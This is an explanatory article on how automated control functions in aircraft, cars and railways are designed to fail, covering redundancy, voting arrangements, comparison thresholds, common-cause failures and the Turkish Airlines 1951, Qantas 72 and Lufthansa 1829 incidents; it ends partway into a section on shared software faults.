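# Redundancy or switching off on fault: how automated control functions in safety-critical systems are designed to fail

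## How an automated function can fail, and how a design can respond

Aircraft, trains, cars and power stations depend on automated control functions. Such a function measures something, computes a response and moves a brake, a valve or a control surface without a person ordering each movement. Parts wear out, wires chafe and sensors drift, so engineers must decide in advance what the function will do when part of it fails. The two basic options are redundancy and a disable-on-fault design. A redundant function has more sensors, computers or actuators than it needs when everything works, so that it keeps going after a fault. A disable-on-fault function detects the fault and switches itself off, leaving the task to a pilot, a driver or a simpler mechanism. The choice depends largely on how much harm results if the function stops and how much results if it does the wrong thing.

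### Stopping and acting wrongly

An aircraft's automatic trim system can fail through loss of function or through malfunction. The system uses a computer-controlled electric motor to set the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the aircraft holds its pitch without the pilot pushing or pulling on the controls. The right setting changes with speed and loading. In a loss of function, the system stops, the stabiliser stays where it was, and the pilot trims by hand. In a malfunction, the motor runs when it should not, and the stabiliser drives the nose up or down against the pilot, who may have little time to work out why.

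*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, defines a failure as any occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. This explicitly includes both loss of function and malfunction. Which is worse depends on the function. For automatic trim, it is usually malfunction. For a fire alarm, it is loss of function, because people can die if the alarm doesn't sound in a fire, whereas a false alarm is a nuisance.

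A measure against one of these failures can make the other more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a trim channel (one complete path from sensor through computer to command) goes dead on one flight in 1,000 and runs away on one flight in 1,000. To guard against loss, an engineer adds a second, independent channel and lets either one drive the motor. Automatic trim is now lost only when both channels are dead, on about one flight in a million, but a runaway in either channel moves the stabiliser, so runaways roughly double to two flights in 1,000. If the engineer instead wires the same two channels so that the motor runs only when both command it, runaways fall to about one flight in a million because both channels must malfunction at once, but automatic trim is lost on about two flights in 1,000 because the loss of either channel disables it.

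A monitor that cuts power to the motor when the motor's movement looks wrong involves a similar compromise. A tighter threshold reduces how far the stabiliser can travel before the monitor acts, but the monitor will then sometimes disconnect a healthy system in rough air.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a separate limit for each kind of failure in automatic landing systems that hand the aircraft back to the pilot when they fail. The limits are in its rules on landing in poor visibility, in the paragraph after *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022). Below the decision height, by which the pilots must have chosen between landing and climbing away, the system may lose its ability to control the landing no more than once in a thousand approaches. The rule on disturbances is much stricter. The system must automatically detect and neutralise a failure before it significantly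 affects trim, flight path or attitude, unless the failure is "extremely remote", a term the FAA uses for events that may happen a few times in the service life of all aircraft of a type. The rules therefore allow plain disconnections to be far more common than uncaught disturbances, which is sensible as long as a pilot is ready to take over.

### Faults that show and wrong data that looks right

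Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) takes both definitions from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. For example, a half-broken wire in the trim system is a fault, and it leads to a failure when the wire breaks completely and the motor stops. The FAA calls a failure latent if it gives no sign when it occurs, such as the loss of a backup channel that nobody has needed yet.

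Some faults in an accelerator pedal's position sensor are easier to detect than others. Designers often set up the sensor so that real pedal travel covers only 20 to 80 per cent of its electrical range. A broken wire or short circuit then gives a reading of 0 or 100 per cent, which pedal travel cannot produce, so the engine computer can recognise the failure at once. A worn sensor, however, might read 60 per cent while the driver holds the pedal at 35 per cent. Electrical checks cannot detect this valid but wrong data, because the reading is within the normal range.

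A computer needs another source of information to detect a sensor reading that is plausible but wrong. Carmakers commonly fit two sensors to the accelerator pedal, wired so that one reading rises as the other falls, and the computer checks whether both readings correspond to the same pedal position. If they don't, at least one sensor is wrong, but the computer often can't tell which. With a third sensor, it can take a majority vote.

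A disable-on-fault design can switch off only for faults it detects. If a sensor goes dead, the function shuts down as intended. But if a sensor gives data that looks valid but is wrong, and there is nothing to compare it against, the function keeps running on that data. The result is then a malfunction instead of the intended loss of function.

### A signal that falls to red and a control that must not stop

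The old railway semaphore signal is a simple example of a design that can safely stop when a part fails. A cable holds the arm up in the "clear" position. If the cable breaks, gravity drops the arm to horizontal, which means "stop". The design needs no second cable or fault detector, because the likely fault produces a harmless result by itself. This works because a railway has a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues define as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Trains waiting at a stop signal meet that definition, although they are delayed.

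Ice can still lock the signal arm at "clear", and gravity then cannot pull it to "danger". Stolte and colleagues, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, note that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation.

The opposite case is pitch control in an airliner whose computers transmit the pilot's commands to the tail with no mechanical backup. No fixed position of the control surfaces would keep the aircraft safe for the rest of the flight, so pitch control has to keep working after a fault. The designers therefore need a second way of performing it, and probably a third.

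Cars fall between the two. A stationary car may be safe, but a car at motorway speed must first come to a stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expresses this formally. A method that preserves the task keeps the vehicle within a set of safe states while the journey continues. A method that ends the task must bring the vehicle, in finite time, into a smaller set of minimal-risk conditions, such as standing on the shoulder, and must stay within the safety limits throughout. The steering and brakes must therefore keep working after the decision to end the trip. The manoeuvre can also cause a collision if other road users do not behave as the planner predicted.

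### Naming what happens after a fault

Engineers use a set of "fail-" terms loosely to describe these behaviours. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and listed some twenty publications on automated vehicles that used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them. Neither ISO 26262 nor SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defined the terms. A 2020 technical report, ISO/TR 4804, did define them, but only for whole automated driving systems. Authors who defined "fail-operational" disagreed about whether such a system carries on as normal after a fault or keeps a core function running just long enough to reach a defined stop.

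Stolte and colleagues classify the behaviours by the system's condition after a particular combination of faults, *f*. They set *o(f)* to 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides the function, and −1 otherwise. If the function continues, they then compare the available performance, *p*ₐ*(f)*, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, which is the level expected of a system without faults.

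| Regime | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | One of two steering motors stops and the other supplies all the torque required |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ | An engine in "limp home" mode continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | An automated car abandons its trip and stops in a safe place |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The system cannot maintain a safe state |

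In their steering example, two electric motors push the same steering rack, with no mechanical link to the steering wheel. When motor A develops a fault, a built-in mechanism stops it from applying any torque. Motor A is fail-safe because it has ceased its function and reached a well-defined condition. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply the nominal torque, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to drive safely. Switching off the faulty motor allows the steering to keep working, because a faulty motor that kept pushing would oppose the healthy one.

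Under these definitions, "fail-operational" describes a system's response to certain faults, not the system as a whole. Automotive engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but a system that handles any one fault well may handle some combinations of two badly. For example, a fail-operational automatic landing system can complete the landing after a first failure, but from then on it behaves as a fail-passive system.

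Fail-passive is the aviation term for a clean disconnection. Under the definition quoted on a pilots' forum, in *Fail-passive Automatic Landing System*, a failure leaves the aircraft nearly in trim and still holding its path and attitude, but the system does not complete the landing, so the pilot takes over. The near-synonym "fail-silent", common in computing, describes a component that gives no output after a failure. It does not imply that anyone is ready to take over. Stolte and colleagues left "fail-silent" out of their scheme, partly because authors do not distinguish it clearly from "fail-safe", and partly because strict silence is hard to achieve. When a system that normally acts all the time stops, the lack of output is itself information to whatever depends on it.

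Some papers have adopted the taxonomy, but usage still varies. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), on remotely driven vehicles, uses its definitions. In *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), however, a system that has lost half its performance can still count as fail-operational. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes a pull-over onto the shoulder as fail-degraded, whereas Stolte and colleagues would call it fail-safe because the trip has ended. When a specification uses one of these terms, it helps to find out which function continues, at what performance and after which faults.

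"Fail-safe" has an even wider meaning in aviation. Under the FAA's fail-safe design concept, designers assume that any single element may fail during a flight, however improbable, and must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. The FAA lists redundancy as one technique for doing this. An aeroplane that continues to fly normally after losing one of its hydraulic systems is fail-safe in this sense, although its hydraulics would be fail-operational in the automotive taxonomy.

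Stolte and colleagues restrict their taxonomy by assuming that the specification is sufficient and that the designers have fully considered the technology's limits, which will matter for functions that learn their behaviour from data. If a camera system is in perfect working order but its output shows a clear road where a lorry is standing, it has no fault by their definition, and none of the regimes describes it. They left that problem to later work and also doubted whether engineers can list the faults of a real, complex system as neatly as the definitions require.

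### What the second source is for

A function that may stop when it fails can still need redundancy. The semaphore needs only one cable because gravity moves its arm to the safe position if the cable breaks. Most electronic functions have no such mechanism and must detect faults, commonly by comparing two sources. The forum's text gives two typical arrangements for a fail-passive landing system: one autopilot with automatic monitors, or two autopilots with automatic comparison between them. In the second arrangement, the aircraft carries a complete second autopilot to help switch off the automatic landing when the two disagree.

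Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues (2024), in *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*, describe two uses of redundancy. It secures the transition to a safe state after a component fails in a fail-safe system, and keeps the function available in a fail-operational one. The second use is more demanding because the system must identify the faulty channel and transfer its work to a healthy one before the vehicle is in danger. For a car's brakes, Tordeux and colleagues give 160 milliseconds as an example of the time available. For steering, they cite 30 milliseconds to detect the loss and 100 to reconfigure. The logic that manages this handover can also fail, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* notes that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect it.

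Redundancy and switching off on fault can also work together in one installation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes the protection of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where hazardous operation requires a permit. The machine may stop at any time, and redundant and diverse equipment can preserve the ability to stop it safely after one component of the protection fails. When the protection can no longer be guaranteed, fail-safe logic withdraws the permit and the operation stops.

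How much equipment has to survive a fault depends on what the system must still do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that an automated vehicle that has to continue its journey in a degraded mode needs different remaining capabilities from one that only has to reach a minimal-risk condition. Designers who treat the state after a fault as either "working" or "not working" miss that difference and may pay for spare equipment that the fallback never uses.

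For aircraft, EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) similarly accepts a fail-passive automatic landing system for decision heights of 50 feet or more, but calls for a fail-operational system when the decision height is lower or there is none. The standard equipment list has two receivers for the landing guidance signal in either case, though EASA adds that a fail-operational system may need more.

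## Comparing and voting with two, three and four channels

A single channel can check only itself. Its built-in tests can examine its memory and power supply and reject a reading that jumps faster than the aircraft can move, but they can't catch wrong data that looks valid. With more channels, the system can compare them. What it can do after a fault depends on how many channels it has and how it combines them.

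### From one channel to four

When two channels, such as the two sensors on an accelerator pedal, disagree, the cautious response is to stop using both and disconnect the function. If one channel has failed its built-in test, the system can drop it and continue with the other, but then has no second channel to check the remaining one against.

In a command-and-monitor pair, the command channel computes the output and drives the actuator. The monitor channel checks that output and can cut the actuator's power, but it cannot control the actuator's movement. The monitor can be simpler than the command channel, which makes it easier to verify, but it can also be wrong. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways. In its models, a faulty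 monitor either accepts an unsafe trajectory, which leads to a malfunction, or rejects a safe one, which stops a healthy function.

With three channels, a system can usually identify the faulty one. If three height sensors read 300, 900 and 905 feet, the system ignores the 300-foot reading and continues. It can still compare the remaining two sensors, so it disconnects if another fault occurs. This is why a fail-operational landing system behaves as a fail-passive one after its first failure.

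One of the designs that Drago and colleagues modelled has three channels, each of which performs the whole driving task, from sensor data to steering commands. The channels run different software so that one programming error is less likely to affect all three. This also means that even working channels seldom produce identical trajectories, so the voter (the unit that chooses between them) has to accept outputs that are only similar. If two are similar, it forwards one of them. If all three differ, or one channel produces no output and the other two differ, it forwards nothing and the car carries out a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance. If two channels produce no output, it forwards the third channel's output unchecked.

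That last rule keeps the car driving longer, but it also sends any unsafe command from the surviving channel straight to the brakes and steering. A more cautious designer would stop the car once only one channel was left. Because a fault in a single voter could disable all three channels, the design has two identical voters, simple enough for engineers to verify completely.

In a four-channel system, three channels can outvote a faulty one. If the system then excludes the faulty channel, two of the remaining three can outvote a second faulty one, and the system can still compare the last two. But if two faults appear at the same moment and produce similar wrong values, the channels split two against two, and the system can't determine which pair is right.

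Engineers can also arrange four channels as two self-checking pairs. Each pair compares its own two channels and switches itself off when they disagree, and the other pair then takes over. The system therefore does not have to determine which of the four values is correct. However, this arrangement tolerates fewer second faults than voting. Four voted channels survive any second fault that occurs after the system has excluded the first faulty channel, whereas two pairs survive a second fault only if it occurs in the pair that is already off. That pair contains one of the three channels that still work, so if all three are equally likely to fail next, the function survives in one case out of three.

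### Counting the failures

Engineers describe voting arrangements with M-out-of-N notation. A two-out-of-three system, or 2oo3, acts when at least two of its three channels call for action. In the earlier trim motor example, letting either channel drive the motor is 1oo2, and requiring both is 2oo2. In general, M channels must wrongly call for action at the same time to cause an unwanted action, and N − M + 1 channels must fail to call for action to prevent a wanted one.

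| Arrangement | Wrong channels that cause an unwanted action | Dead channels that cause loss of function |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1oo2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2oo2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2oo4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3oo4 | 3 | 2 |

For a given number of channels, raising M, the number that must agree, makes malfunction less likely and loss of function more likely. At least three channels are needed to tolerate one failure of either kind.

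Suppose each channel has a chance *q* = 10⁻⁵ of going wrong in an hour, all channels are healthy at the start of the hour, and they fail independently. With one channel, the function follows whatever that channel outputs, so the malfunction rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

With a second channel, the function can be disabled whenever the two disagree. If each channel has a probability *q* = 10⁻⁵ of being wrong in a given hour, the chance that exactly one is wrong and the function is lost is 2*q*(1 − *q*), or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The chance that both are wrong is *q*² = 10⁻¹⁰. This is an upper limit on the chance of a malfunction, because the two wrong values must also be close enough to pass the comparison. A fleet that flies a million hours a year would have about ten malfunctions a year with one channel. With two, it would have about 20 disconnections a year and at most one malfunction in 10,000 years.

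With three channels and a two-out-of-three vote, the system loses its correct majority when at least two channels are wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the two wrong channels agree, the function malfunctions. If all three channels differ, it disconnects. The third channel removes nearly all the disconnections that the second one introduced. Two self-checking pairs give a similar result. Each pair has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of switching off, and the chance that both do is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

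These figures hold only if all channels are healthy at the start of every hour. If faults stay hidden for 1,000 hours, each channel's chance of being wrong by the end of that period is about 1 in 100, and the chance that two of three are wrong is about 3 in 10,000. Averaged over the period, that is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the earlier figure. It matters just as much that the channels fail independently. A shared power supply that disturbed two channels once in a million hours would cause far more trouble than the coincidental faults counted here.

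### Choosing a value and deciding when to reject one

Voting on a yes-or-no command is simple, but channels that measure a quantity such as height never agree exactly, so the system has to turn several numbers into one. Middle-value selection sorts three readings and uses the middle one. For readings of −8, 998 and 1,003 feet, it gives 998. An average would give 664, because the faulty reading of −8 pulls it down.

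If one of three sensors fails, the middle value still lies within the range of the two healthy readings, however large the error. The method also doesn't require deciding which sensor has failed. But the middle value is wrong if two sensors err in the same direction. Designers therefore usually add a comparison that excludes a faulty sensor before another one fails.

A comparison needs a threshold because the readings of two healthy sensors differ slightly with their tolerances, positions on the aircraft and sampling times. Boeing's redesigned software for the 737 MAX, for instance, uses a threshold of 5.5 degrees to compare two angle-of-attack sensors. Many systems also have a persistence time, which is how long a disagreement must last before the system acts on it.

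Suppose the difference between two healthy angle sensors varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a computer compares them ten times a second. If the computer disables the function at the first difference above 3 degrees, it will switch off a healthy system about every 40 seconds. Raising the threshold to 5 degrees increases the interval to about two days, which is still far too short for an airliner.

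If the computer instead keeps the threshold at 3 degrees and waits for five such differences in a row, false alarms almost disappear. A sensor with a constant error of 4 degrees still trips the comparison after about a second on average. With a 5-degree threshold and the same five-in-a-row rule, that sensor would go undetected for about 20 minutes. These numbers assume each comparison is independent of the last. In practice, a gust can make two sensors disagree for a second or more, so designers have to choose wider thresholds or longer waiting times than this calculation suggests.

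A wrong command can keep acting while the system waits to confirm that the channels disagree. If the command can move a control surface at 30 degrees a second, a persistence time of half a second allows 15 degrees of travel before the system reacts. A fault that comes and goes faster than the persistence time may never trip the comparison.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: two altimeters without a comparison

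On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine of the 135 people on board died. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traces the start of the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo.

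The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, used the height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left altimeter marked its own data as unusable. Each altimeter labelled every height it sent. "Normal" meant that the altimeter had detected no error, and two other labels meant that receiving systems should ignore the value. During the approach the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet, which is impossible in flight but within the altimeter's design range. Tests after the accident showed that the altimeter must have labelled at least some of these negative heights "normal".

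The autothrottle has a landing mode that reduces the engines to idle just before touchdown. The mode starts when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps are sufficiently extended and a few other conditions hold. At 2,000 feet the last of these conditions was met, and the autothrottle closed the throttles. The right autopilot, which used the correct height from the right altimeter, continued to follow the descent path to the runway. As the speed fell, it kept raising the nose to maintain lift.

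The crew had selected 144 knots. The speed dropped below that at about 750 feet, and the stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took over, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled them back. By the time the throttles were fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet left.

If the left altimeter had stopped sending data, the autothrottle would have switched to the right one and the landing would probably have been uneventful. The second altimeter protected the autothrottle against lost data but not against wrong data. In effect, the autothrottle had one channel and a spare, and it would switch to the spare only if the faulty channel detected its own fault.

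Boeing estimated that in 2008 there were 2,075 incidents in which an altimeter was dead or its fault produced an error message, and 456 in which an altimeter gave a wrong height without any warning. Self-checking therefore missed about 18 per cent of the faults. The 737 NG fleet, which includes the 737-800, flew about 7.98 million hours that year. If all 456 incidents belong to that fleet, each altimeter gave an unflagged wrong height about once in 35,000 hours, roughly three times the rate assumed for *q* above. Individual aircraft can be much worse than this average. A recorder on the accident aircraft showed 148 wrong heights in 1,143 flights, or about one for every eight flights.

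The pilots could in principle have compared the two height readings, which the autothrottle did not do. The captain's display showed −8 feet, while the first officer's showed the true height. The safety pilot, who was observing the flight, remarked on a radio altimeter failure, and the captain confirmed it. But the crew's manuals did not explain that the left altimeter fed the autothrottle. Dekker (2023), in a human-factors report for the Dutch investigation, points out that the crew received no flag, light or warning about the fault. The aircraft also had to descend onto its approach path from above, a manoeuvre in which idle thrust looks normal.

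Besides the missing comparison, the Dutch Safety Board found that the crew had contributed by failing to monitor the airspeed and not carrying out the stall recovery correctly. In four comparable incidents, crews ended the unwanted landing mode by disengaging the autothrottle. Boeing had discussed two such cases in 2004 and concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because it judged that the pilots, on whom the design relied as its second channel, had enough warning to intervene.

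From 2006, new 737s with a different manufacturer's autothrottle had software that compared the two altimeters and allowed the landing mode to start only if they agreed within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use that software, and no authority had made it mandatory.

The comparison also left gaps. A wrong value may reach the engines by several routes, and a comparison protects only those where it is installed. When the investigators tested the software with both autopilots engaged, one autopilot began its own landing manoeuvre based on the wrong height, and its command put the autothrottle into landing mode even though the altimeters disagreed. The comparison could prevent this mode from starting but could not end it once it had begun.

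### Qantas 72: three units and a gap in the filter

The flight control computers of an Airbus A330 compared their data sources, but a wrong value still reached the controls. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It carried three air data inertial reference units, which supply speed, attitude and other flight data to other aircraft systems. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one unit began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. Two minutes later, the flight control computers commanded the nose down.

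The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft pitched about 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

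The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An angle that is too high leads to a stall, so the flight control computers lower the nose to prevent one. They received three independent values of this angle and compared them. When all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first and second. When either of those two differed significantly from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead of the new data.

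This worked for a single spike. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first arrived just as the remembered value expired, and the false angle could enter the calculation. Airbus had told the investigators that its filter handled steady drift, single spikes and all but one very specific pattern of repeated spikes, according to a passage of an interim report that petermcleland copied into *AF447*, a thread on a pilots' forum.

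Middle-value selection would have ignored these spikes without any timer. If the three angles are 2, 2 and 50 degrees, the middle value is 2, while the average of a healthy 2 and a false 50 is 26. Airbus instead averaged one sensor from each side of the fuselage to balance differences between the sides. According to another extract from the interim report, posted by Diversification (2011) in *AF 447 Thread No. 5*, one sensor sits on the left and two sit on the right, and the two sides can give different values when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. The middle value would then always come from the right. Averaging reduced this everyday error, but it left the computers dependent on the filter to keep out the rare spikes.

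The faulty unit did little to help the comparison, because it sent false air data, including the angle of attack, as valid. The ATSB found that the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, could be sent as an angle of attack. None of the unit's built-in tests looked for that kind of error. The unit did detect errors in its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, and flagged those data as invalid.

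Some units of the same model had another fault, called "dozing", in which they stopped sending data for the rest of the flight. The ATSB's interim report *In-flight upset* (2009) notes that losing data from one of three units does not normally matter to the operation of the flight. More than a hundred people were injured when a unit instead kept sending plausible-looking data.

The ATSB described the filter as very effective and knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had caused a pitch-down, so the evidence does not show that comparing three sources works badly. It classed the effect as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and found that the frequency was within the limit set by the certification rules. But the accident shows how hard it is to find an error in the comparison logic. Airbus had put the design through peer reviews, a safety assessment,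 simulations and tests in the early 1990s, and none of them exposed the weakness. The ATSB (2011) separately found that the safety assessment had not fully considered frequent spikes from one of the units.

The investigators never established what triggered the spikes, so Airbus's software was easier to fix than the faulty unit. Airbus changed how the software monitored and filtered five quantities, including the angle of attack, and all of Qantas's A330s had the interim version by November 2009, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. The units' manufacturer also committed to improving their built-in tests to make them more likely to detect the same fault.

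### What the extra channels cost

Every additional channel needs a sensor, a computer, wiring and often a separate power supply. The aircraft carries the weight of this equipment on every flight. Designers also have to find room to keep the channels apart, so that a single fire or leak does not reach all of them.

More equipment also means more repairs. If each channel develops a fault once in 100,000 hours, three channels together produce one about every 33,000 hours. Passengers may never notice these faults, but technicians have to deal with them. The Dutch Safety Board found that Turkish Airlines recorded 235 radio altimeter faults on its 52 Boeing 737-800s between January 2008 and February 2009. Its technicians replaced antennas 57 times and exchanged or replaced altimeter computers 59 times, without finding a lasting solution. With one altimeter per aircraft instead of two, they would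 probably have had about half as much of this work.

Without repairs, three channels can be worse than one. With the same *q*, the first of three channels fails after 33,000 hours on average, and one of the remaining two fails after a further 50,000. A fixed two-out-of-three vote therefore loses its majority after about 83,000 hours on average, while a single channel lasts 100,000. Voting helps over short periods, such as a flight, after which someone can find and replace the failed channel. An aircraft that departs with one of its three channels failed has a two-channel system for that flight.

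The comparison logic adds complexity, which makes the behaviour after a fault harder to predict. The Dutch investigators counted eight certified versions of the autothrottle software for the 737 NG, and these did not all respond to a false height in the same way. The autopilots' response depended on which altimeter was wrong, how it had labelled the value and which autopilot was flying. With both autopilots engaged, it also depended on which flight control computer had started first. In some tests both autopilots disconnected, and in others the aircraft began to raise its nose for a landing.

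Extra channels can also stop a system in which nothing has failed. In Drago and colleagues' model of the three-channel car, three healthy channels with different software may occasionally choose three different trajectories. The voter then finds no majority, and the car starts its stored stopping manoeuvre, which does not always end safely in the model.

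## Faults that redundant channels share

In the example of three voted channels, at least two were wrong in about three of every ten billion hours. That figure assumes that the channels fail independently, that the voter works, and that faults occur at random, as they do when parts wear out. Designers can protect the voter by keeping it simple and fitting two, as in the three-channel car. Keeping the channels independent is harder because they pass through the same weather, get the same maintenance and often run the same software. Design mistakes also violate the assumption that faults occur at random.

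In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several channels fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a sociological study of redundancy in aviation, describes several. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 above the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and reservoirs. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same mechanics checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the seals that prevent leaks.

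### How a small shared fraction dominates

Engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model. They divide each channel's failure rate *q* into a shared part, β*q*, and an independent part, (1 − β)*q*. In the simplest version, a shared failure affects every channel at once. For three channels with a two-out-of-three vote, the chance of losing the correct majority is then approximately

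β*q* + 3[(1 − β)*q*]²

Suppose *q* is 10⁻⁵ per hour, as before, and 5 per cent of each channel's failures are shared. The shared term is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The independent term is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly 2,000 times smaller.

| Event in one hour | All failures independent | 5 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, wrong | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Two channels, both wrong | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three channels, two or more wrong | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
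| Four channels, three or more wrong | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A fleet that flies a million hours a year would have one such joint failure every two years, instead of one in about 3,000 years. Redundancy still helps, since a single channel would fail ten times a year. But however many identical channels the designer adds, they cannot reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of 1/β, here 20. A third channel prevents most disconnections, but it does almost nothing about a fault that all three share. To reach a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, the channels could share no more than one failure in 10,000.

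As with independent failures, the function malfunctions if the channels with wrong outputs agree and disconnects if they don't. Drago and colleagues include both outcomes in their model of the three-channel car. They also allow a common cause to affect only two of the three channels, which is enough to outvote the third. They assume that voters fail only independently, which is reasonable only if real voters are as simple and well isolated as those in the model.

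Engineers rarely know β precisely, because shared failures are rare and each arises in its own way. Watson and Edwards (1979) reported that the effect of such failures on redundant safety systems was generally hard to assess, and used data from the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries to define and classify them. If β might be anywhere between 1 and 10 per cent, the calculated rate of joint failures can vary tenfold, while adding a fourth channel hardly changes it.

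### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen vanes and one that worked

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. Two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze during the climb, according to an interim report by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU, 2015). At about 19,500 feet, where the air was −35 °C, the two vanes' recorded angles stopped changing, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 4.6.

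The flight control computers compared each of the three angles with their average and would reject a data unit whose value was too far from it. As long as units 1 and 2 passed this check, the computers used only those two for control. They were therefore using the two frozen values, and the working vane, connected to unit 3, was used only in the comparison.

Like the A330, the A321 has a stall protection that lowers the nose when the angle of attack reaches a threshold. The threshold falls as the aircraft flies at a higher fraction of the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated in the climb, the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, which put the computers' frozen angle 0.3 degrees above it. The autopilot was still on, and in that mode the protection activates only when the angle is one degree above the threshold. The co-pilot, who had noticed something odd in the speed display, disengaged the autopilot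 shortly before 31,000 feet, and the protection activated immediately.

Over the next 15 seconds he pulled the sidestick back, eventually to three-quarters of its travel, but the nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over about 45 seconds after the autopilot disengaged, pulled the stick fully back and levelled the aircraft at 27,000 feet.

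About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct angle, because it now differed too much from the two units with frozen vanes. Middle-value selection would not have solved the problem. With two vanes frozen at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, it could never give less than 4.2, and the threshold would have dropped below that as the aircraft gained speed.

The commander had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold level flight. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook, and an automatic fault message indicated a problem with the third vane. They exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who at first suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off, but this made no difference, so they turned it on again. The technicians then looked at the angles and suspected that the first two vanes had frozen.

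At 08:59, about 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only one source left and changed to Alternate Law, a mode with fewer protections. This loss of redundancy disabled the protection that had been commanding the nose down, and the crew regained normal control. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

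On 8 December, Airbus turned this into a procedure for crews, who were to switch off two of the three data units if the same thing happened again. Airbus warned that otherwise even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day.

The BFU's interim report does not explain why two vanes froze and the third did not. The manufacturer's examination found no contamination, damage or defect that could account for it. Two vanes had also frozen on an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered both of those sensors when the aircraft was rinsed during maintenance three days before the crash.

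### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Wear affects each channel at a different time, but a programming error is present in every copy of the software from the start. Every copy that receives the triggering input will fail, so replacing the failed computer with another running the same program doesn't help.

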